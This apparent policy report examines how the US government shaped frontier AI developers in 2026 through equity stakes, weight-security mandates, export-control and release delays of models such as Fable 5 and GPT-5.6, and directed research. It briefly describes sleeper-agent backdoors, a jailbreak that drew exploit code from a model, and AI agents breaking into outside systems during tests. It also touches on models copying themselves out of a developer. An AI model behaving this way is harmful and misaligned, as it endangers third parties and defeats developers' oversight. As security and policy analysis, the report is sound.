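OpenAI's offer became public six days after the company delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest when it decides whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A separate fund could reduce this conflict, especially if its managers had long terms and no role in regulation. But the more a fund is protected from politics, the less say it gives the public in how companies behave. The Sanders bill tries to provide both political protection and a public voice, and makes its commissioners responsible for financial solvency as well as public safety.

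Critics also worry that a government stake in an AI developer might make a rescue more likely. In the financial crisis of 2008, the rescues came before the ownership. The US government took about 60 percent of General Motors and 92 percent of the insurer AIG when it rescued them, and had sold its shares by about 2013. Mallaby suspected that Altman wanted to show investors that the government would send OpenAI enough business to keep it afloat. If lenders believed that, OpenAI could borrow more cheaply for risky plans, as with the implicit rescue promise described earlier. The Sanders bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could use other money, and people who relied on the fund's payments would have a reason to demand a bailout.

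Government stakes could lead to favoritism even if no company fails. The American Action Forum fears that companies seeking work from AI developers would win it through ties to the White House rather than the quality of their products. Hillman would accept a federal stake where a technology is strategically important and private investors will not pay for it. OpenAI's technology is strategically important, but private investors will pay for it. Equal stakes in all the leading developers, as Altman proposed, would reduce favoritism among them but could still leave newcomers at a disadvantage.

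The American Action Forum objects to equal stakes too, because directors with the same instructions on every board could lead competitors to coordinate. Some coordination might improve safety. In the earlier example of five companies, the formula from *Racing to the Precipice* gave a 50 percent risk of disaster, which would fall to zero if a common owner made the companies care half as much about which of them won. But the Sanders bill forbids the commission to coordinate how the companies compete, so the bill might give up much of this benefit.

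Supporters have good replies, but these do not all favor the same kind of stake. Any large holding would let the public share in the gains. Mallaby estimated that 5 percent of the twelve biggest companies involved in AI, including Apple, would give each citizen under 18 a one-time sum of just under $20,000. A tax could raise money for the same purpose without making the state a shareholder. A board seat could give officials early warning of a dangerous training run, but a stake on Intel's terms would give them no inside information. A reporting law could give a regulator the same warning without the state owning shares.

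Taxes and reporting laws are weaker substitutes for a stake when the goal is to give the public a voice in the company. A regulator can forbid a release, but directors can also influence how much computing power a company devotes to safety research and whether its chief executive keeps the job. This is a reason for the state to hold voting shares with board seats. A passive 5 percent stake would create some of the conflict between owning and regulating without giving the public any voice.

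### Foreign state investors

Foreign governments already own shares in American developers through their investment funds. State funds from Singapore and Qatar took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round, which the investment firm ICONIQ led (Anthropic, 2025). MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024, and Qatar's fund also invested in xAI that year.

American law encourages foreign state investment funds to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review even a small foreign investment in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. A fund that gives up these rights can avoid a review.

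A passive investor can still influence a company that wants more of its money. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei acknowledged that Gulf investors might gain some soft power this way. He thought Anthropic should accept their money and refuse any conditions. Refusing conditions has since become easier, because Anthropic has large cash reserves and can sell shares to the public. The founders could also outvote a foreign fund that bought its listed shares, just as they could outvote Washington.

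### Ownership and the pace of AI

With a passive stake, the company still decides how fast to move. A golden share could let officials block a release but would not let them order a faster one. Under the Sanders bill, public directors would share in decisions about speed and safety, and a later president could appoint commissioners who preferred speed.

An equity stake would give a government somewhat more to lose from falling behind in an AI race. If the US government had promised citizens a share in OpenAI's growth, it would not want customers to switch to a Chinese model. Losing those customers would be a financial and political setback, but far less serious than the loss of military security that governments fear from a hostile state's lead in AI.

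The public would bear most of the harm from a disaster no matter who owned the developer. Limited liability would protect the government as a shareholder just as it protects private investors, so a small stake would do little to make the government more careful. The public directors in the Sanders bill could give up profit for safety without fear of a shareholder lawsuit, but the record of older state-owned industries is a better guide to whether they would.

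A government stake in an AI developer might change how foreign governments treat the company. Intel, which earned 76 percent of its 2024 revenue abroad, warned that having the US government as a large shareholder could subject it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions. An AI developer could also face suspicion, particularly from foreign agencies that send it sensitive data. Those agencies might switch to domestic models, and their governments might then pay to develop better ones.

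## Security mandates: protecting models, premises and staff

A foreign government that cannot buy a stake in an American developer may try to steal from it. The US government can respond by imposing a security mandate on the developer. A strict mandate can determine who works at the company and what they may tell outsiders, though it does not change who owns the company.

### What a thief could take

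Model weights are the most obvious target. A thief who copies them gets the result of a training run without paying for it, and can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards.

Training methods are harder to protect because they are not stored in a single file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, notes that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that someone can reveal one in a brief conversation. Other companies can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own models on its answers. Guards around a data center do not prevent this practice, known as distillation.

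An attacker may prefer to sabotage a model rather than steal it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes "sleeper agent" models, which researchers trained to pass safety tests and misbehave later. A spy with access to a training run might plant such behavior in a model meant for the US military.

The warnings about theft are stronger than the public evidence. War on the Rocks (2025) calls Chinese espionage against AI developers "an active siege." In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China, but the stolen files described chips and data-center systems, not model weights. The lack of public cases involving weights is only weak reassurance, since skilled thieves leave few traces and companies have little reason to announce a loss.

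### Five levels of security

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues created the usual scale for protecting weights in a 2024 RAND report. Each level corresponds to the attackers it would probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals looking for easy opportunities.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: the ordinary operations of leading cyber powers.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

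No company had reached level 3 by July 2025, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Anthropic still wanted better protection for its weights in November 2026, and this was one of its reasons for delaying its next model.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from several developers, wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that a company cannot change quickly.

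Level 5 would change how researchers work. The main network would have no connection to the internet. Computers that handle the weights would be in separate enclaves inside it, where only code the company had tested and signed could run. Researchers could not write and run code interactively there. This would affect interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings and often serves safety, because it needs direct access to the weights. Outside the enclaves, experiments that AI models write and run would face lighter review. The rules could therefore slow some safety research more than some work on new capabilities.

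A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would protect the weights even if other defenses failed. If the limit were one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to send one terabyte. But the developer would face the same limit, so it would have to move large files on encrypted drives and might be unable to train a model across several data centers.

Secure areas would have no windows or wireless devices, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Anyone without the highest of five grades of approval would need an escort. Staff would fill out a background questionnaire modeled on the government's form for security clearances. Those in the most sensitive jobs would also have to report foreign contacts and travel, and accept limits on where they could work next.

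### What the law requires

Congress has not set a general security standard for frontier developers. The binding federal rules apply to particular contracts or technologies, and rules elsewhere leave companies considerable choice.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security clauses in defense contracts; clearance rules for classified work | Developers with those contracts | Binding |
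| Deemed-export rules | Employers whose foreign staff could see controlled technology | Binding |
| California's frontier AI law | Large developers | Binding duty to publish and follow their own plan for securing unreleased weights |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Binding duty to provide adequate cybersecurity |
| Federal security partnerships | "Willing" companies | Voluntary |
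| Draft federal guidance on AI data centers | Any operator that chooses to use it | Voluntary |
| Level 5 standard | Any developer that chooses to use it | Private draft |
| National security standards for high-risk developers | Every high-risk developer | Proposed |

The partnerships come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June. It gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop them. The government can offer intelligence about threats, test a company's defenses and help vet its staff. The memorandum also treats developers as a possible threat and tells agencies to make sure no company can disable or secretly alter a system the military depends on.

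Voluntary guidance can become binding through procurement. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found no security standard specific to AI data centers. NIST, the federal standards agency, has since drafted guidance and invited comments until September 25, 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, warns companies that the draft may influence federal purchasing requirements. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST also included the level 5 draft and a RAND standard for level 3.

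### The case for a mandate

Developers have their own reasons to protect expensive research. But in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and that a company that tightens security alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Nevo wants a national program to make level 5 possible. In the version published by the Washington think tank IFP, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA would help developers search their software for weaknesses.

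*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compared four approaches for AI: mandatory federal standards, approval for federal use, industry certification and voluntary cooperation. Mandatory standards would come with inspections, government penetration tests (attempts to break in) and the power to suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues expected these standards to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden. The ratings are informed judgments, because the researchers lacked the data to establish which of the other industries' systems had worked best.

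Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that security at frontier developers is a national responsibility, not a private business decision. Their November proposals are for the president, who can already direct agencies to help developers and can put conditions in federal contracts. A general mandate with inspections and fines would probably need a new law.

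### Does security buy time?

Better security slows a developer down but can preserve its lead. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals, and a theft would wipe out that lead. With weak security and a 50 percent chance of theft, its average lead is three months. If strong security delays it by two months but cuts the chance of theft to 10 percent, the average rises to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 months. Under these assumptions, strong security increases the average lead only if the chance of theft would otherwise exceed 40 percent.

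The chance of theft and the delay that level 5 would cause are both unknown. A stolen model might also close less of the gap than the example assumes, because the thief would still need chips and training methods to build the next one. Losing two months would matter much more in competition among American companies, which are often only a few months apart. A mandate that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage, though it could still favor rich companies over small ones and foreign companies over American ones.

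The time gained through security helps safety only if the developer uses it for testing and research. Even then, *Racing to the Precipice* and *Safety Not Guaranteed* disagree about whether a modest lead over a hostile rival makes a race safer. The case for security is stronger if the thief would use the model more recklessly than its developer would.

Security can also reduce danger directly. Thiergart and colleagues note that many defenses against spies would also work against an AI model that tried to copy itself out of the company. For example, the internet access that led to OpenAI's September pause would have been much less likely on an isolated network.

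### Foreign staff

About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to research cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A rule against foreign staff would therefore affect the researchers developers depend on most. Before Trump's executive order in June 2026, officials considered barring foreign employees at American developers from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

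A week after the memorandum offered help with vetting, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on June 30.

Just Security recommends checking employees' contacts and conduct rather than excluding them by nationality, with the most thorough checks for the few people who could move weights or disable safeguards. Supporters of nationality rules can argue that even an honest employee could become a risk, because a foreign government may threaten their relatives and China's 2017 intelligence law requires its citizens to assist state intelligence work. But excluding Chinese researchers could send them to Chinese developers, along with everything they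 have learned. Checking contacts and conduct seems better for most jobs, because it limits access without creating that risk. Chinese citizens would still face strict export rules in some weapons-related work.

Vetting has limits. Mitch and colleagues report that the United States once screened workers at high-risk chemical plants against a terrorist watchlist and found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism, but a trained spy is unlikely to be on such a list. California law also gives workers the right to request a copy of some background reports, and those copies can expose counterintelligence information. The government could keep the evidence and give the company only a recommendation, but then an employee might lose access without learning why or being able to correct a mistake.

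### Secrecy and safety research

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may produce usable instructions for making one, and a report on a broken safeguard may help criminals get around it. The government can classify such findings, which legally restricts them to people with security clearances.

Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. This usually excludes a developer's independent research. But if the developer tests its model jointly with an intelligence agency, the results may be classified, and the developer may be unable to share them with most of its own safety team. A competitor could then repeat a mistake that the tests had revealed, and outside researchers could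 not check whether the agency had interpreted the results correctly.

The line is hard to draw because the same method can make a model both safer and more useful. For example, training on human ratings made chatbots more polite and much better products. Officials who feared helping China might keep such a method secret even if publishing it would make Chinese models safer. That secrecy could leave Americans less safe if a disaster in China would also harm them.

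There is little direct evidence of how much classification would slow AI safety research, but the government's secrecy about its own rules is a warning sign. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of a new process that could influence AI development were confidential. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) found it unclear which models the administration's unpublished framework covered and whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could prevent Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, from providing a second opinion.

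Officials can reduce the damage by publishing their findings without the secret details. In 2023, the NSA and CISA published common weaknesses that their testers had found in large organizations, without naming the organizations. They could do the same for flaws in AI models if someone had the time and authority to clear the results for release.

### When the state moves inside

A security rule is mostly a business expense if a developer can meet it with its own staff and have an independent auditor check the work. The company still chooses whom to hire and what to build. Shops that accept payment cards already follow an industry standard of this kind.

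The state gains influence inside a developer when the company needs continuing approval or information from officials to operate. If senior researchers need security clearances, the government can remove a researcher from a project by withdrawing that person's clearance. An official stationed at the company may learn of a training run before the board does. An executive who acts on secret intelligence may be unable to explain the decision to employees or shareholders.

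Government help with testing creates a similar dependence. CISA once spent about eight months attacking a federal agency's network to expose its weaknesses, while commercial tests usually last two or three months. A test like that could greatly improve a developer's security, but it would also show officials how to break in. Mitch and colleagues expect some developers to refuse the help because any weaknesses found might bring more scrutiny.

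A developer may have to accept some of this influence to reach level 5. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks can stop the best spies, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts or a new law that lets the government help. The government would also need more capacity, since its clearance agency has a backlog and CISA cut its testing staff in 2025.

Cleared employees might also come to see their work as part of a national mission, because they would read intelligence about foreign rivals and report their own contacts abroad. Colleagues who disliked this might leave. This could plausibly increase what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity between the teams, though a shared mission could also make staff take theft and sabotage more seriously.

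### Setting the pace from behind a fence

Under a security mandate, the developer still decides when to train and release its models, but the rules limit how fast it can work. A regulator that could suspend a developer for poor security would have direct influence over that pace. Regular secret briefings on Chinese progress might make losing to China seem worse, but an audit or a fine would not. The mandate would make developers spend more on preventing thefts, but the public would still bear most of the harm if the defenses failed.

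Ordinary protection against thieves gives a foreign government little reason to respond. Level 5 security could alarm a rival, because isolated sites with cleared staff resemble a weapons program, and a rival that cannot see inside may assume they are one. A rival that could no longer steal from the developer would also have to spend more on its own research. Level 5 would also make a treaty to slow AI development harder to verify, since foreign inspectors would need access to buildings designed to keep out spies.

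## Government control over which models are released, and to whom

A security mandate keeps outsiders away from a model while it is still inside the developer. Release control starts to matter when the developer wants to give customers access. A government can delay a release without owning shares in the company, and the developer earns little from a new model until it can sell access to it. The leading developers also have users and staff in many countries, so a rule about foreign access can also stop a domestic launch.

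Officials may be able to delay a model's release without a formal rule. A lawsuit against the government can take months, and a new model may lead the field for only part of that time. If officials ask a developer to wait two weeks, it will usually lose less by agreeing than by suing.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the draft would have let developers voluntarily give national-security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that the order "gets in the way" and that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

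*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a call from David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and let China take the lead. The two legal scholars agreed that a 90-day review would be a real drawback, and they doubted that government testers could keep up, since companies had recently released six models in three months. But they thought the security benefits outweighed these problems, and warned that without a settled process the White House would improvise in a crisis and overreach. The Commerce Department shut down access to Fable 5 17 days after they published this warning.

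Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a process with three steps, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. Officials measure a model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model."
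2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who use the model early to protect critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long they may have it before its public release, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

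The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. Being able to help someone design a biological weapon, or deceiving its own developer, would not make a model count as covered. Because the threshold is secret, a developer has to ask officials whether it applies. A published limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to plan for, but Tech Policy Press notes that developers can structure their training to stay under such a limit. Additional training that uses little computing power can also give a model new abilities without crossing the limit.

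One section of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one by executive order anyway, unless an existing law or a new one from Congress supported it. But the disclaimer covers only what that section authorizes, and another section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, which included the Commerce Department's power over exports.

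### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 9 to July 1

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute.

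Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic responded by cutting off access to both models for all users.

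The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. But *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model.

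The letter's legal basis was doubtful. It cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the letter nevertheless applied to foreigners from every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use.

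The same essay questions whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic itself has often warned about. However, the rules on releases inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the fact that someone could copy a model with great effort should not make every answer an export.

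In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the department's authority plausible but the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the controls in court on June 23, and the department withdrew them a week later.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The company objected that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It argued that recalling every model with a flaw like this would essentially stop all frontier releases.

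Anthropic later reported tests that support this objection. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

The administration blamed Anthropic's response to the discovery. A senior official called the response "recklessness," according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials could also reasonably worry that if researchers had found a way past the safeguards within days of the launch, someone else might soon find a more dangerous one. Mythos showed what the underlying model could do without safeguards.

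The jailbreak would be a reason to restrict the model for everyone until Anthropic had fixed it. It does not explain a rule based on nationality, since an American criminal could use it too. The rule led to a general shutdown only because Anthropic could not determine its users' nationalities.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public on July 1. The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable's users lost access for about 19.

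Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

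### GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

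Officials made a request to OpenAI but cited no law that required it to comply. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. But in OpenAI's own tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack without producing a complete working attack by itself. It therefore stayed below the critical level of cyber risk defined in OpenAI's safety rules, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

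OpenAI complied with the government's request to stagger the release but objected to making such requests routine, arguing that they keep the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer systems. It said a short delay was the best way to reach a broad release. OpenAI proposed customers, and the government gave feedback on the names (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The company also planned to use the delay for two more weeks of testing by human experts, who would look for weaknesses.

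After further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release the model to the public on July 9, 13 days later than planned. Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable a week earlier, but a White House official denied that the administration had approved OpenAI's release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*.

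It is hard to judge how freely OpenAI agreed. Two weeks earlier, Commerce had shut down a model from its competitor Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats that as an implicit threat to every developer. But Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the shutdown, so it may have wanted their help as well as feared their power.

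### A licensing system without a license

In July, the government moved from delaying models to choosing their users. OpenAI had its own program, Daybreak, for giving selected organizations early access. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) wrote on July 18, citing a CNBC report, that both Daybreak and Glasswing now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House still described participation as voluntary.

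*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework that the June order required by the August 1 deadline, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. On August 4, representatives of more than ten companies reviewed it at a closed meeting. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the framework covered only closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service. Officials told the companies that they would not test open-weight models, which anyone can download, for now.

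This exemption is odd from a safety standpoint, because a developer that has published its weights cannot recall the copies, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the secrecy also favored the largest companies, because they had read the rules and most open-source developers had not. A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, but it was still secret when Conner wrote about it in Lawfare on October 13.

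A few days later, Emil Michael, a vice chair of the president's AI task force, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael was responsible for the task force's relations with developers and had earlier negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. He cited Anthropic as an example, saying that it had refused to pull back a jailbroken model in June and had been under export controls within two hours, according to Stan (2026), *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

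The Center for American Progress, which is critical of the administration, calls the result de facto licensing. The description is mostly right, because the government had a threshold, a test, a say over who could use a model and a punishment for companies that refused. By December, according to VandeHei's reporting, the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. But companies had no legal duty to apply for permission, and they lacked the usual protections of a license, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and a right of appeal.

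Without those protections, officials can favor some companies over others, and outsiders may never find out. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one developer's model but allowing a competitor's because he or his family has invested in the competitor, though it cites no case in which this happened. It also accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted the same way.

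The lack of a settled process is also a problem for officials who want to be careful. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government uses blunt measures because it has no standard way to assess a model or respond in proportion. A review before launch does not solve this by itself. Fable had been through one, but the department treated it as a threat to national security three days after its release.

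### The proposals in Congress

Anthropic objected to the procedure in June, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the publication Transformer compared three proposals that would provide a legal basis for blocking releases. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by December 4.

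Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement the June order disclaims.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in a field where a delay of a few weeks is major news.

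A law could still leave officials with too much discretion if they alone judged the danger. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, and suggests that Congress might be able to overrule the restriction. Officials would have to withhold details that could help an attacker, such as how a jailbreak works, but they could still publish the reason for a delay and its length.

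### Models already running inside a developer

The government's measures in 2026 mostly affected who outside a developer could use its models. While a model's release is delayed, the developer's staff can still use it to write code and run experiments, and a spy can still try to steal it.

| Stage | What the US government did in 2026 | Could a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Asked developers to pause work on breaking encryption | Formally, yes |
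| Use by the developer's own staff | Obtained promises of better internal controls | Yes |
| | Barred foreign employees from two models for 18 days | No |
| Early access for partners | Asked to test models first and approved the partner lists | Formally, yes |
| General release | Asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 | Formally, yes |
| After release | Required a license for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No |

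The letter's ban applied to foreign employees within Anthropic, but American staff could keep using the model. The ban restricted access by nationality and did not make the model safer.

A simple calculation shows what delaying a model's release can and cannot do. Using illustrative numbers, suppose that each day a model is public carries a 0.01 percent chance of a disaster from misuse, and each day the developer runs it internally carries the same chance of a disaster from an accident. A new model replaces it after 180 days, whatever happens.

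| Government action | Danger from public misuse | Danger inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Delay of 18 days, no repair | 1.62% | 1.8% |
| Delay of 18 days, and a repair that halves the daily danger from misuse | 0.81% | 1.8% |

The wait helps mainly if the developer uses it to fix something important, but Anthropic's new classifier fixed a bypass that, by the company's account, gave attackers nothing new. Neither the wait nor the fix changes the last column.

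The danger from developers' internal use of models is real. Yicai reported that, shortly before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Holding back a public release would not have prevented those break-ins or the internet access that led to OpenAI's September pause.

Release control could still improve safety inside a developer indirectly. Government testers might notice a dangerous ability and warn the company. A developer that expects a thorough test has a reason to look for problems earlier, and a developer that expects a delay gains less from rushing the end of training. These effects are plausible but probably weak under the June order, because the official benchmark measures cyber abilities and developers can use a model internally before the 30 days begin.

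A long delay in releasing a model could make dangers inside the developer harder to see. Outside researchers cannot study a model they cannot use, and the public may underestimate what developers already have. Meanwhile, the company can use its unreleased model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before using new models for AI research addresses this problem, but the government did not require any developer to wait.

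The September commitment that Trump and company leaders signed was meant to address risks inside developers. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its four points center on independent audits and "robust internal controls." If the companies keep to it, the commitment could do more about internal accidents than delaying a launch could.

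### Slower releases in a continuing race

These events suggest that a government does not always speed up an AI race. The Trump administration had promised to remove obstacles to American AI, yet it held back one leading developer's model for 13 days and took another developer's off the market for 19 days. The companies would have preferred to move faster. Officials worried about cyberattacks, which would harm hospitals, banks and voters, and the companies would have paid for only part of the damage.

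The delay of two or three weeks did not affect training, so it probably did little to slow the development of dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project estimates that even Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would set them back by only days. The shorter delay mattered more to customers, who could switch to a competitor, than to the pace of research.

Fear of other countries also led the administration both to delay controls and to impose them. In May, Trump postponed the order because he thought testing might cause the country to lose its lead over China. In June, his officials cut off foreigners' access to Fable. A government that fears both losing its lead and letting foreigners use its best models will want its developers to train models quickly and release them slowly. That would widen the gap between the models developers can use internally and those available to everyone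 else, leaving the most capable ones with the companies and the state.

The state also gained an advantage from the delays, whether or not they made the public safer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the June memorandum that offered developers help with security also tells agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals." The NSA, whose director decides which models the review covers, was already using an earlier version of Mythos. With early access, its staff can find flaws in American software before criminals do, and can find flaws in foreign software and keep them for spying.

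Early access also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. A spy might then get information about several developers by breaking into one agency.

### Who controls the pace of release

Officials now share the decision about when to release a model to the public, while developers still decide when to train one. The White House maintains that release timing rests "entirely with the companies," so officials could deny having approved a model they had cleared if it caused a disaster. This deniability weakens one of the main reasons to expect a government to be more careful than a company, which is that voters can hold it responsible.

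This kind of delay loses a developer sales. Officials may let through a model that helps an attacker, or they may hold back the industry and take the blame if China catches up. The public would bear most of the harm from an attack, as it would without any government review. Officials have a political reason to consider that harm, but their benchmark leads them to focus on cyberattacks rather than on accidents inside the developer.

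Foreign competitors responded to the Fable shutdown almost at once. The day after the Commerce Department's letter, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and use across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model a day later, and Japan's Sakana advertised one that carried no risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser see all of these as responses to American policy. A developer cannot train a frontier model within days, so the shutdown more likely affected the timing and advertising than the decision to build. But it showed foreign governments that Washington could cut off an American model without warning, which gives them a reason to pay for their own alternatives.

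## Directed research and compulsory orders

Release control begins once a developer has a model to release, but a state can also influence what the developer works on before then. It usually does this by paying for the work, though some laws let it give orders. In the fall of 2026, US officials asked developers to stop a line of research, and the developers did.

### How a state sets a research goal

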